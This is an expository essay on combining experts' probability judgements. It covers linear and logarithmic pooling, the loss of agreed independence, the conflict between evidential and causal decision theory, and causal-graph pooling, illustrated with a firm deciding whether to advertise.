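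People also choose weights for reasons that have nothing to do with who is right. A board might give two directors equal weight because they have equal standing, or because neither would accept less. The weight of 0.5 then doesn't represent anyone's probability that Ines is right, so the board has no reason to raise it to 0.9 when the firm advertises. Lehrer's weights, which record how the members rate one another's expertise, are closer to the probabilities that the informational reading requires, but they still differ from them because several people can be expert at once and all of them can be wrong.

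Even when the weights do measure who is likely to be right, Ines may be right about the firm and Paul about the rival. Suppose that on each question exactly one adviser has the right probability, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Let r be the probability that the same adviser is right on both questions. Then:

covariance = (2r − 1) × ¼ × (a₁ − a₂)(s₁ − s₂)

This is the linear pool's covariance multiplied by 2r − 1. The linear pool is correct if r is 1, and there is no dependence at all if r is 0.5. The table applies the formula to Ines and Paul, with advertising again costing 1 and withdrawal worth 10:

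| Probability that the same adviser is right on both | Withdrawal if the firm advertises | Withdrawal if it does not | Value of advertising | Value of not advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |

Advertising has the higher conditional expected value whenever r exceeds about 0.58. When advertising is cheap, a slight tendency for the same adviser to be right on both questions is enough to reverse the advice. If advertising cost 6, r would have to exceed about 0.97.

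Whether r is high depends on why the advisers disagree. Suppose Ines is convinced that demand is collapsing, which would drive the rival out and prompt the firm to advertise, while Paul is convinced that demand is steady. Whoever is right about demand will probably be right about both companies, so r is close to 1. But if Ines bases her forecast of the firm on knowing its managing director, and her forecast of the rival on reading the rival's accounts, being right about one is little evidence that she is right about the other. Then r is close to 0.5, and the average greatly exaggerates the connection.

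### The sure-loss argument

Some philosophers argue that it is irrational for a group to lose an independence its members agree on, because doing so exposes the group to a sure loss. Elkin and Pettigrew give a version of this argument with two people, Bill and Sue, who disagree about a biased coin and today's weather. Bill gives heads a probability of 1/4 and rain 7/10, while Sue gives heads 3/5 and rain 2/5. Both think the coin and the weather are independent. They average their opinions with equal weight but continue to believe that the two are independent.

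A bookie then buys four tickets from them, one for each combination of coin and weather. Each ticket pays $1,000 if its combination occurs. Bill and Sue have two ways of working out a fair price. They can use the pooled probability of the combination, or they can multiply the pooled probabilities of its two parts. Since they believe in the independence, they accept either price, and the bookie pays whichever is lower:

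| Combination | Price from the pool | Price from multiplying | Bookie pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and rain | $207.50 | $233.75 | $207.50 |
| Tails and rain | $342.50 | $316.25 | $316.25 |
| Heads and no rain | $217.50 | $191.25 | $191.25 |
| Tails and no rain | $232.50 | $258.75 | $232.50 |
| Total | $1,000 | $1,000 | $947.50 |

Bill and Sue receive $947.50 and must pay out $1,000 because exactly one ticket will win, so they lose $52.50 whatever happens. Elkin and Pettigrew accept that the loss of independence may be harmless as far as knowledge is concerned, but they think no group should commit itself to a guaranteed loss.

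Bill and Sue lose money because they use two price lists. If they had taken all four prices from the pool, they would have received $1,000 and broken even, as they would have if they had multiplied every time. The bookie's profit is the $1,000 stake times twice the size of the pooled covariance, which is 0.02625 here, so it measures how far the two lists differ. The argument therefore shows that a group cannot adopt the averaged opinion and still believe in the independence, but it does not show which to give up.

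Kyburg and Pittarelli's original argument does not have this weakness, because all its prices come from the average. Their bettor believes only that a coin's probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and he sets his odds by averaging the two extremes. He buys a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and sells one for $25.50 that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. If the coin's true probability of heads is p, his opponent's expected profit in dollars is:

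150p − 250p² − 12.5

This is zero at 0.1 and 0.5 and positive between them, with a maximum of $10 at 0.3. Whatever the bias is, the bettor cannot expect to win, and he will almost certainly lose if he keeps offering these odds.

However, a similar trick works against a bettor who keeps the tosses independent. Suppose he prices every ticket as if heads had a probability of 0.3 on each toss. His opponent buys a ticket from him for $9 that pays $100 on two heads, and sells him one for $18 that pays $60 if the first toss is heads. The opponent's expected profit is 100(p − 0.3)² dollars, which is positive for every bias p except 0.3 and comes to $4 at either extreme.

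Averaged odds thus lose money if the true bias lies between the two extremes, and independent odds lose money if it differs at all from the chosen value. The fair odds depend on how likely the bettor thinks each bias is. If he thought every value from 0.1 to 0.5 equally likely, he would give two heads a probability of about 0.103, which is between the independent figure of 0.09 and the averaged figure of 0.13. The tosses would still be dependent for him, but less so than in the average.

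Elkin and Wheeler consider the reply that a group should set all its prices by the pooled probabilities. They answer that the two meteorologists would then have to pay for useless information. Suppose someone offers the meteorologists a ticket for €48 that pays €100 if it rains. Their averaged probability of rain is 0.475, so they decline. But if they first learned that the coin had landed heads, they would value the ticket at €51.25 and buy it. Heads has an averaged probability of 0.4, so they should pay up to 0.4 × €3.25 = €1.30 to learn the result. Neither meteorologist would pay anything alone, because however the coin landed, the first would refuse the ticket and the second would buy it.

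This objection is better than the one about sure loss, since it applies even to a group with a single, consistent set of prices. It is convincing for a coin and the weather. With the two urns, though, it would be sensible to pay to see a ball from the first urn before betting on the second. The objection shows that the dependence is absurd when nothing links the sources' errors on the two questions.

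### Treating the opinions as evidence

Instead of pooling, one can treat each source's report as evidence and update on it. Statisticians call this the *supra-Bayesian* approach. Weatherson (2021) defends it in *Mixing Expert Opinion* with three cases about marbles.

An organiser draws a marble from an urn that holds 25 white and 25 black ones, marks it invisibly, and puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random. An expert who finds seven white marbles in the jar gives the marked one a probability of 0.7 of being white. A listener who knows the set-up can work out from that number what the expert saw. A second expert also reports, and the three cases differ in what this expert sees:

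- *Separate evidence*: the organiser replaces all nine unmarked marbles before the second expert looks. If the experts report y and z, the listener's probability should be yz ÷ (yz + (1 − y)(1 − z)). Two reports of 0.7 give about 0.84, because each expert has independent evidence for the same conclusion.
- *Partly shared evidence*: the organiser replaces only some of the nine. The right answer is then close to a weighted average of the logarithmic pool and the formula for separate evidence.
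- *Unequal evidence*: one expert sees a jar of 20 marbles and the other sees 10 of those 20, but the listener does not know who saw more. The listener should roughly adopt whichever report is further from 0.5, since a stronger opinion usually reflects more evidence.

The same pair of reports can therefore call for different responses. If the experts report 0.6 and 0.8, the results are:

| Relation between the experts | Listener's probability |
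|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 0.86 |
| About half the evidence shared | 0.78 |
| One expert saw more | 0.80 |

The equal-weight linear pool gives 0.70 and the logarithmic pool 0.71. Weatherson concludes that pooling formulas are poor even as approximations because they don't account for how the experts are related.

The same reasoning shows when the firm's choice should become informative. Suppose the organiser plays the game twice with separate urns. A white marked marble means that the firm advertises in the first game and that the rival withdraws in the second. Ines reports 0.9 in both games and Paul reports 0.1 in both. If their evidence is separate, the listener gives each marble a 0.5 probability of being white, and a 0.25 probability that both are. The marbles remain independent despite the disagreement, because nothing learned in one game bears on the other.

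Suppose that only one adviser saw the real jars, and the other unknowingly saw random jars without the marked marbles. If a single toss of a fair coin decided who saw the real jars in both games, the probability that both marbles are white is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. The listener should then adopt exactly the linear pool, including its dependence. If a separate toss decided this for each game, the probability would return to 0.25. Since the reports are the same in all these cases, no formula that uses only the reports and fixed weights can be right in every one.

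Full updating requires the listener to judge how likely each expert was to report each number in each possible state of the world. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, regard this method as correct but unrealistic for most people. They propose a shortcut that multiplies the sources' probabilities for each atom and rescales the results to sum to one. For a single yes-or-no question, this is Weatherson's formula for separate evidence.

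The shortcut preserves agreed independence in many cases. With only the four act-state atoms, it does so for the same algebraic reason as the logarithmic pool, but it can fail when there are more atoms. In the earlier example where the advisers disagreed about a newspaper story, multiplication lowers the probability of withdrawal given advertising to about 0.26, whereas the logarithmic pool gave 0.375.

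Easwaran and colleagues also distinguish updating from finding an opinion to represent a group. A group usually needs such an opinion after its members have explained their reasons to one another and stopped changing their minds. Weatherson leaves open what a listener should do about experts who know each other's opinions and still disagree. The evidential approach therefore suits a firm that consults Ines and Paul separately better than a board that includes them both and has to state a collective view.

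### Independence with a causal basis

Bradley and colleagues take a position between Laddaga's and that of Lehrer and Wagner. They hold that a group should preserve a unanimous judgement of independence when that judgement rests on a unanimous view about what causes what, but need not preserve other shared independences. On this view, the group should keep the coin and the weather independent, because everyone agrees that they are causally unconnected, but it need not preserve independence in the racehorse example.

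We cannot tell from the probabilities alone which independences have such a basis. In one of their examples, all the members of a group consider X and Y independent given Z. Some think that X causes Y through Z, others think that Y causes X through Z, and the rest think that all three are unconnected. They agree that the independence holds but not on why. A rule that uses only their probabilities must treat this agreement the same as one with a shared explanation.

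Genest and Wagner concluded from their impossibility theorem that preserving independence is an unreasonable requirement. Bradley and colleagues concluded instead that a group should first settle its causal judgements and then combine probabilities in a way that respects those judgements.

The coin of unknown bias shows that the causal judgements have to be complete. Everyone agrees that one toss does not influence the next, but the bias affects both, so someone should treat the tosses as independent only if they know the bias. A source who is certain of the bias has no reason to mention it, so two sources who are certain of different biases could both describe the tosses as unconnected. If the group preserved that independence, it could not use earlier tosses to improve its predictions of later ones.

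The same could happen with Ines and Paul. If each is certain about the level of demand, both may leave it out of their causal pictures and say that the firm's choice and the rival's are unconnected. A shared causal picture that included demand would keep the two choices independent only given the level of demand. The firm would then have reason to accept some dependence while it was unsure which adviser was right about demand. To find out whether this is the case, the firm has to ask its advisers why they disagree, as well as whether they think one company's move affects the other's.

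## What evidential and causal decision theory do with a pooled opinion

Suppose the firm has asked its advisers why they disagree and has concluded that exactly one of them is right about both companies. The dependence in the average is then informative, and advertising is a sign that the rival will withdraw. This doesn't settle whether the firm should advertise, because advertising still costs 1 and has no influence on the rival, and evidential and causal decision theory disagree about whether such a sign is a reason to act.

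### Hypotheses about what depends on what

The versions of causal decision theory developed by Brian Skyrms (1980) and David Lewis (1981) suit pooled opinions well, because they describe an agent who is unsure which of several hypotheses is true. Each of Lewis's *dependency hypotheses* is a complete account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that such a hypothesis gives, for every available act, the chance each outcome would have if she chose that act. Skyrms's hypotheses describe the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence, such as the level of demand. Gallow shows that the two versions agree under a few assumptions, chiefly that each hypothesis together with an act fixes the chances of the outcomes.

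Write K₁ to Kₙ for the hypotheses and V(A, K₁) for the value of act A if K₁ is true. The two theories then rank acts by these sums:

causal value of A = P(K₁) × V(A, K₁) + … + P(Kₙ) × V(A, Kₙ)

evidential value of A = P(K₁ | A) × V(A, K₁) + … + P(Kₙ | A) × V(A, Kₙ)

Causal theory weights each hypothesis by its unconditional probability, and evidential theory weights it by its probability given the act. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes the evidential value of an act as the causal value it would have after the agent learned that she was going to perform it.

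A linear pool has the same form, with sources in place of hypotheses. "Ines is right" means that withdrawal would have a chance of 0.9 if the firm advertised and 0.9 if it did not. Her pooling weight is the probability of this hypothesis, and her adjusted weight is its probability given the act:

| | Plain probability | Probability if the firm advertises | Probability if it does not | Value of advertising | Value of not advertising |
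|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines is right | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 | 9 |
| Paul is right | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Causal decision theory uses the first column of probabilities for both acts, so advertising is worth 4 and not advertising is worth 5. Evidential decision theory uses the second column for advertising and the third for not advertising, so advertising is worth 7.2 and not advertising is worth 1.8.

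In this example, the causal values equal the pool's unconditional expected values, but they can differ if the advisers think advertising has an effect. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, both advisers thought withdrawal was five percentage points less likely with advertising. Suppose they think advertising causes this difference. Averaging their opinions with fixed weights puts the chance of withdrawal at 0.475 with advertising and 0.525 without, so the causal values are 3.75 for advertising and 5.25 for not advertising. Using the plain pooled probability of withdrawal, 0.5, would give 4 and 5 and leave out the harm that advertising does. To apply causal theory correctly, the firm needs the advisers' separate opinions as well as the pooled table.

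### How the firm's choice resembles Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to *Newcomb's problem* in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that the million is 90 per cent likely to be there if the agent takes one box and 10 per cent likely if she takes both. The evidential values are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so evidential theory recommends taking one box. Causal theory recommends taking both, because that yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains.

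The firm's choice has the same structure. Not advertising is better by 1 whether the rival withdraws or stays, and advertising is evidence of the better state but doesn't cause it.

But the two correlations have different origins. In Newcomb's problem, something about the agent causes both her choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the box. Ines and Paul also predict the firm's choice, but the rival does not respond to their forecasts. The firm's choice is informative only because the firm doesn't know which adviser is right.

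Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, gives an example of such a correlation with no common cause. Two meteorologists estimate the chances of rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai on the same day. One puts both chances at 0.8 and the other puts both at 0.4, and each treats the two events as independent. You know that one of them is right about both chances, but have no idea which. If it then rains in New Orleans, your probability of bad air in Shanghai should rise from 0.6 to about 0.67, although you are certain that the two events have no causal connection. Stern uses the example against the *Causal Markov Condition*, which implies that two things are probabilistically independent if neither influences the other and they share no cause. He accepts that this may be true of objective chances, but argues that it is not true of a rational person's opinions.

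The evidence for the correlation also differs. Newcomb's predictor has a long record of success, and the people who took one box are mostly rich. People often cite this as a reason to take one box. The firm has no record of companies that advertised against unanimous advice and then saw their rivals withdraw. It got its figure of 0.82 by weighting two forecasts equally and assuming that one adviser is right about both companies.

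### The case for acting on the evidence

An evidential theorist can reply that these are the firm's conditional probabilities. If the firm accepts the averaged opinion, it accepts that withdrawal is 82 per cent likely if it advertises and 18 per cent likely if it does not, so it should expect to do better by advertising.

A bet can test whether the firm accepts the pooled opinion. Suppose the firm has just advertised, the rival has not yet moved, and someone offers a ticket for 80 that pays 100 if the rival withdraws. On the pooled opinion, the ticket is worth 82. If the firm buys it, an evidential theorist can ask why the firm should have ignored the same probability when deciding whether to advertise. If the firm refuses, it does not believe the pooled opinion. The forum post *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* poses this test for Newcomb-like problems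 in general, and suggests that some people reject evidential theory's advice because they doubt the stated probabilities. Many people who think the firm should not advertise would probably refuse the ticket too. If so, they disagree with the pooled opinion and need not reject evidential decision theory.

The evidential argument is most persuasive when the advisers are certain. Suppose Ines is sure that the firm will advertise and the rival will withdraw, while Paul is sure that neither will happen. According to the average of their opinions, the firm is certain to gain 9 if it advertises and nothing if it does not. Causal theory still recommends not advertising, because by its calculation the expected gain is 5 without advertising and 4 with it.

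*Causal Decision Theory is false* uses a similar case as a refutation. An agent must choose between two bets on the same proposition. The first wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false, while the second wins $1 or loses $10. The first bet is $9 better either way, so causal theory recommends it. But the agent is certain to lose if she takes the first bet and certain to win if she takes the second.

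### The case against it

Causal theorists can accept all these probabilities and still advise against advertising, because choosing to advertise cannot make Ines right. Stalnaker (1980) makes this point in a letter to Lewis about Newcomb's problem. He grants that if an agent who took both boxes had taken only one, she could rationally have bet on getting the million. But she has no reason to regret her choice, since acting differently would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts". Similarly, a firm that has advertised can buy the ticket on withdrawal and still think advertising was a waste of money.

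Jeffrey, who developed the evidential theory, later proposed a test that leads to a similar result. An act is *ratifiable* if it is still the best one when the agent supposes that they have chosen it. If the firm supposes that it will advertise, Ines's weight rises to 0.9. With that weight held fixed, advertising is worth 7.2 and not advertising is worth 8.2, so advertising is not ratifiable. If the firm supposes that it will not advertise, advertising is worth 0.8 and not advertising is worth 1.8, so not advertising is ratifiable.

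*Egan and Agents* explains what goes wrong in such comparisons. To rank two acts by the evidence they give, an agent has to imagine choosing each of them and trust both pieces of evidence. But the fact in question is already settled, so one of the two must be misleading. The firm ranks the acts wrongly whether Ines or Paul is right. If Ines is right, not advertising is worth 9, but the firm values it at only 1.8. If Paul is right, advertising is worth 0, but the firm values it at 7.2.

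Evidential theory can also recommend paying to avoid information. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook that contains the student's exam problem, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000. Evidential theory recommends paying, because she would take both boxes once she knew the contents, and that would be bad news. The firm is in a similar position. If it learned which adviser was right, it would not advertise, and would expect 9 or 1 with equal probability, or 5 on average. Advertising without finding out has an evidential value of 7.2, so evidential theory recommends that the firm pay up to 2.2 to remain ignorant. This assumes that finding out is not a sign that either adviser is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 result by Nielsen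 that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

Causal theory also has a well-known counterexample, which the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007. Paul (not the firm's adviser) can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and is fairly sure he isn't one, but he also thinks only a psychopath would press the button. Causal theory recommends pressing, because it weights the possibility that he is a psychopath by its low plain probability. Most people think he should take into account what pressing would reveal about him.

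This objection does not help the case for advertising. Pressing the button is worse for Egan's agent than leaving it alone if he is a psychopath and better if he isn't, so learning which is true would change which act he preferred. In a reversal, the same act is better according to every source, so learning which source is right could not change the firm's preference. In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, Gallow distinguishes two kinds of news an act can bring: that the world is good, and that the act is in a position to make it better. He holds that the first kind does not count in favour of the act. Advertising gives the firm only the first kind, since it wastes 1 whichever adviser is right.

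The causal theorist seems to have the better argument in the firm's case. The examples with guaranteed winnings are still a problem for causal theory, but they depend on a correlation that the agent cannot doubt, and the firm has good reason to doubt the correlation in its case.

### If the firm already knows its reasons

Some evidential theorists use the *tickle defence* to argue that the two theories do not conflict even in Newcomb's problem. If the agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box, then once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and evidential theory recommends taking both boxes. Real agents have no such tickle, but Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires can also make her choice irrelevant as evidence about the box.

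Khan (2023) sets out the reasoning in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let C be the common cause of the choice and the state, and let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires.

- C can affect a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, so P(act | T and C) = P(act | T and not C).
- Independence is symmetrical, so for an agent who knows T, the act is no evidence about C.
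- The act was evidence about the state only because it was evidence about C, so P(state | act and T) = P(state | T).

For the firm, "Ines is right" takes the place of C. The first step then requires Ines and Paul to agree on how likely a firm with given reasons is to advertise, and they may. Suppose both think that a firm inclined to advertise does so 95 per cent of the time, but Ines gives a 90 per cent probability that this firm is inclined to advertise and Paul gives 10 per cent. When the firm notices that it is inclined to advertise, Ines's weight rises to 0.9 and the pooled probability of withdrawal rises to 0.82. That probability is now the same whether or not the firm advertises. Advertising is worth 7.2 and not advertising is worth 8.2, so the reversal disappears.

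The inclination is still a sign of what the rival will do. But the firm has this news before it acts, so it has no reason to spend money on getting it.

The defence fails if the advisers disagree about how likely the firm is to act on its reasons. Suppose both know that the directors favour advertising, but Ines thinks they are 90 per cent likely to go through with it and Paul thinks 10 per cent. The firm's choice is then as informative as before, even if the firm knows its own reasons. Stern mentions a parallel exception in Newcomb's problem, which arises if the predictor also considers whether the agent will follow through on her inclination.

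Another difficulty is that the agent has to acquire this self-knowledge before she decides. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, she gradually leans towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value, and the correlation fades as she approaches certainty about what she will do. Huttegger explains that she can get stuck before she reaches certainty, at a point where the two acts have equal value. With the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, the acts have equal value when the probabilities of the million given each act differ by only 0.001. For the firm, the probabilities of withdrawal given each act must differ by 0.1, so an undecided firm could drift towards advertising and get stuck at that point.

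Huttegger describes other plausible models of deliberation that avoid this trap and lead to taking both boxes. He accepts that evidential and causal decision theory can still conflict when a decision maker "expects not to be fully effective as an agent", which is close to the problem of following through. Khan finds that Huttegger's approach needs questionable further assumptions to reconcile the theories in decisions where each act looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it.

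### Probabilities for one's own choices

If the firm's acts had no probabilities, assuming that the firm performs a particular act could not change the advisers' weights. So if Levi is right to reject such probabilities, the problem would not arise. He held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent who is still deciding has no degrees of belief about which act she will perform. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn also argued that a model of decision should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts.

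The objection has little force against outside advisers like Ines and Paul, but it applies when the firm adopts their average as its own opinion and so comes to believe, while it is still deciding, that it is 50 per cent likely to advertise.

One reason for suspicion is that people often measure probabilities by the bets someone would accept, and a bet on one's own act can change the act. For example, a firm that stood to win a large bet by advertising would have a new reason to advertise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce holds that agents may have these probabilities even if bets cannot measure them. A thermometer can likewise change the temperature of the liquid it measures. Joyce adds that causal theory does not need probabilities for acts, so Levi's objection counts only against evidential theory.

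Joyce also holds that an agent who regards herself as free need not base her beliefs about her own acts on the evidence she had beforehand. The firm could therefore ignore both advisers' forecasts of what it will do, but not while keeping the rest of the averaged opinion. If it believes that it is 90 per cent likely to advertise if Ines is right, 10 per cent likely if Paul is right, and that each is equally likely to be right, then it must also believe, by the rules of probability, that it is 50 per cent likely to advertise. To ignore the forecasts, it has to stop assuming that whichever adviser is right about the rival is also right about the firm. The advisers' probabilities about the rival then average to 0.5 whether or not the firm advertises, and both theories advise against advertising.

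Stern reaches a similar result from a claim about free choice. He suggests that a choice is fully the agent's own only if the chances, just before she decides, do not favour any option. With two options, anyone who was right about the chances would give each a probability of 0.5. All the opinions that might be right would then agree on the act's probability, which is enough to keep the act irrelevant in a linear pool. Evidential theory would recommend the same option as causal theory, because a genuine choice would give the agent no evidence about matters she could not influence. Stern does not claim to settle whether choices are like this. Ines's forecast may rest on years of experience with the managing director, and it is hard to believe that all of that experience becomes irrelevant at the moment of decision.

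An agent can also know too much about herself to accept the pooled probability. Skyrms proves that someone who knows she will maximise causal value, and how she would break ties, is certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so she gives taking one box a probability of zero. The evidential value of taking one box is then undefined, and the theories no longer conflict. A firm that knew this about itself would give advertising a probability of zero, so it could not accept an average of 0.5.

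### Reversals that causal theory does not prevent

Causal decision theory prevents reversals that arise because an act is a sign of something it does not affect, but it cannot prevent a reversal that is already present in the plain probabilities. In the more extreme version of the rain example, both forecasters put the chance of no rain at 0.5, but the logarithmic pool put it at about 0.78, which made a ticket that both thought overpriced look worth buying. Buying the ticket is no evidence about the weather, so it has the same value under evidential and causal theory.

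The logarithmic pool puts the probability of no rain above 0.5. Someone who was merely unsure which of the two forecasters to believe could not hold that opinion, because however they divided their probability between the forecasters, no rain would get at most 0.5. Causal decision theory and linear pooling together guarantee that unanimous advice is not overruled when the sources share the same payoffs.

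## Ways of pooling that keep the choice irrelevant

The firm can avoid the reversal without choosing between evidential and causal decision theory if it stops averaging whole joint opinions. It can average conditional probabilities, agree on causes before pooling, leave the two opinions unmerged, or ask its advisers to vote. In the main example, Ines gives both moves a probability of 0.9, Paul gives both 0.1, withdrawal is worth 10 and advertising costs 1. With these numbers, all four methods lead the firm not to advertise, but they require different information from the advisers and fail in different cases.

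### Averaging the conditional probabilities

The smallest change is to ask the advisers a different question. The firm takes three steps:

- It asks each adviser how likely the rival is to withdraw if the firm advertises, and how likely if it doesn't.
- It averages the answers to each question, using the same fixed weights for both.
- It ranks the acts by the conditional expected values that result.

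Ines answers 0.9 to both questions and Paul answers 0.1 to both, so with equal weights both averages are 0.5. Advertising is worth 4 and not advertising is worth 5.

The reversal arose because assuming that the firm performs an act shifted weight towards the adviser who had expected that act. Here nobody assigns a probability to the firm's advertising, so the weights cannot shift. If the sources have the same payoffs, the pool therefore keeps every ranking they share, as it does when they agree on the probability of each act. This holds even when they think the act makes a difference to the state. The firm also doesn't have to assign probabilities to its own choices, which Levi thought impossible.

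The firm may still want a joint opinion, for example to price a contract that depends on what both companies do. It then needs a probability for advertising as well. Averaging 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.5, and multiplying this by the averaged conditional probabilities gives the second row of the table:

| | Firm advertises, rival withdraws | Firm advertises, rival stays | No advertising, rival withdraws | No advertising, rival stays |
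|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the joint opinions | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Joint opinion built from separate averages | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

No weighting of Ines's and Paul's joint opinions produces the second row, because both give each of the middle two atoms 0.09. They also agree that the chance that the companies both move or both do nothing is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, but in the second row it is 0.5. A ticket that pays 100 in that event is worth 82 to each adviser, yet the firm would refuse to buy it for 60. The averaged conditional probabilities are therefore suitable for choosing an act, but not for betting on combinations of acts and states.

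When the sources see a connection between act and state, the result depends on whether we average their probabilities for the state given the act or for the act given the state, just as it changed when the sources in Pennock and Wellman's example reversed their arrow. Suppose that A is the act and B the state in that example. Averaging the sources' probabilities for B given each act gives 0.6 with A and 0.45 without it. Averaging their probabilities for A given B and given not B, and then calculating the probability of B given each act, gives about 0.69 and 0.57. A decision maker at least has a reason to prefer the first method, since it chooses the act and wants to know about the state.

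The wording of the question put to an adviser also matters. Bradley and colleagues distinguish an *evidential* conditional probability, which supposes that the firm turns out to advertise, from a *causal* one, which supposes that an outside intervention makes it advertise. Suppose an adviser thinks demand is equally likely to be weak or steady. If demand is weak, she gives the firm an 80 per cent chance of advertising and the other company an 80 per cent chance of withdrawing. If demand is steady, both chances are 20 per cent. She thinks neither company influences the other. Her evidential probability of withdrawal given advertising is 0.68, because advertising would be a sign of weak demand. Her causal probability is 0.5, which she finds by removing any influence on the firm's choice from her model, setting the choice to advertising, and recalculating. An evidential decision theorist would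 ask her for the first number and a causal theorist for the second. Ines and Paul, as the main example describes them, would give the same answer either way.

Fixed weights lead a firm to misprice bets when the dependence is real. If exactly one adviser is right about both companies, and the firm has just advertised, a ticket that pays 100 on withdrawal is worth 82. A firm using fixed weights would value it at 50 and sell it too cheaply.

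### Agreeing on causes before probabilities

Bradley and colleagues propose pooling in two stages. In the first, each source draws a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects and no chain of arrows returns to its starting point. The group then combines these graphs into one. In the second, the group pools the sources' probabilities for each variable, given each combination of values of its direct causes. Multiplying these pooled probabilities gives a joint opinion that fits the combined graph.

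Ines and Paul both draw no arrow between the firm's choice and the rival's. The group therefore pools the probability of each choice separately, gets 0.5 for both, and gives each of the four combinations of choices a probability of 0.25, as in the second row of the table above. In the drought case, this method gives the dangerous combination of drought and instability a probability of 0.12, whereas averaging gives 0.16.

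The weights can differ from one variable to the next, which the linear pool does not allow, so the aid agency can trust different experts on rainfall and on conflict. If Ines knows the firm's managing director and Paul has read the rival's accounts, the firm might give Ines three quarters of the weight on its own choice and Paul three quarters on the rival's. The probability of advertising is then 0.7, and the probability of withdrawal is 0.3 whether or not the firm advertises, so advertising is worth 2 and not advertising is worth 3.

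The questions are also easier to answer. Bradley and colleagues use a graph in which rainfall affects crop yields, yields affect political conflict, and yields and conflict both affect famine. If each variable has two values, a full joint opinion requires 15 separate numbers, such as the probability of high rainfall with low yields, low conflict and severe famine. The two-stage method requires nine, each about one variable at a time.

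The method preserves the independence that the agreed graph implies, so the result depends on what the graph contains. Suppose that Ines is sure demand is weak and Paul is sure it is steady. Both accept that each company has a 90 per cent chance of making its move if demand is weak and a 10 per cent chance if it is steady. These beliefs yield their opinions in the main example. If the group includes demand in the graph, with arrows to both companies, it pools the probability of weak demand to 0.5 and keeps the agreed 90 and 10 per cent chances. The probability that the firm advertises and the rival withdraws is then 0.41, as in the linear pool.

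So the two-stage method brings the dependence back when the advisers' disagreement has a common source and the graph includes that source. This seems right. Advertising still has no influence on the rival in the graph, so the causal probability of withdrawal is still 0.5 under either act. Tammet and colleagues similarly argue that reducing each proof to a single probability before combining them loses the information about which uncertain premises they share.

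#### When the graphs disagree

The first stage is harder if the sources draw different graphs. In an example from Bradley and colleagues, three experts agree that rainfall affects crop yields but disagree about the rest:

| Does this arrow belong in the graph? | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop yields affect famine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Famine affects political conflict | Yes | Yes | No |
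| Political conflict affects crop yields | No | Yes | Yes |

No expert's graph has a loop. But each of the three arrows has a two-to-one majority, and together they form a loop from yields to famine to conflict and back to yields. The second stage cannot start from a graph with a loop.

Bradley and colleagues prove that with three or more variables no rule for combining graphs can do all of the following:

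- accept any loop-free graphs that the sources may draw
- always produce a loop-free graph
- decide each arrow only by what the sources think about that arrow, without favouring either yes or no
- avoid always copying the graph of one fixed source.

The most practical method is to use the order of events. If everyone agrees on when things happen, and that causes come before their effects, no voting rule can produce a loop. A firm that must decide before its rival can often rely on this. The group can also require more than a simple majority for each arrow. To rule out loops with four variables, each arrow needs the support of more than three quarters of the experts, which means all three in the example. The group can instead settle the arrows one at a time and skip any that would close a loop, but then whoever sets the order can influence the result. Or it can let one trusted expert draw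 the graph and pool only the probabilities.

A high threshold can make the group treat the choice as irrelevant even when no member does. Suppose three advisers all believe advertising would affect the rival, one through prices, another through the rival's lenders and the third through its staff. Each route has only one supporter, so even a simple-majority threshold excludes all three. The group's graph then has no path from the firm to the rival, and the second stage treats them as independent. Bradley and colleagues recognise this problem and leave it open.

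Experts who disagree with the group's graph may also find the second-stage questions odd. An expert who thinks famine, not crop yield, causes conflict still has to say how likely conflict is given a low yield. He could answer evidentially, causally, or by supposing that the group's graph is right. Bradley and colleagues don't know how to derive this last answer from his own opinion.

In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) merge two causal models only if they are *compatible*, rather than forcing every disagreement into a single graph. Compatibility roughly means that, for each variable the models share, one model's account of its causes can be read as a more detailed version of the other's. The merged model keeps the conclusions of both. They find that experts' models often fail this test in cases such as crime prevention and radicalisation in prisons,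 so they also define looser versions of it and ways to merge only the parts that fit. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (2020) extends the approach to experts who disagree because they concentrate on different parts of a problem, as the three advisers with their three routes might.

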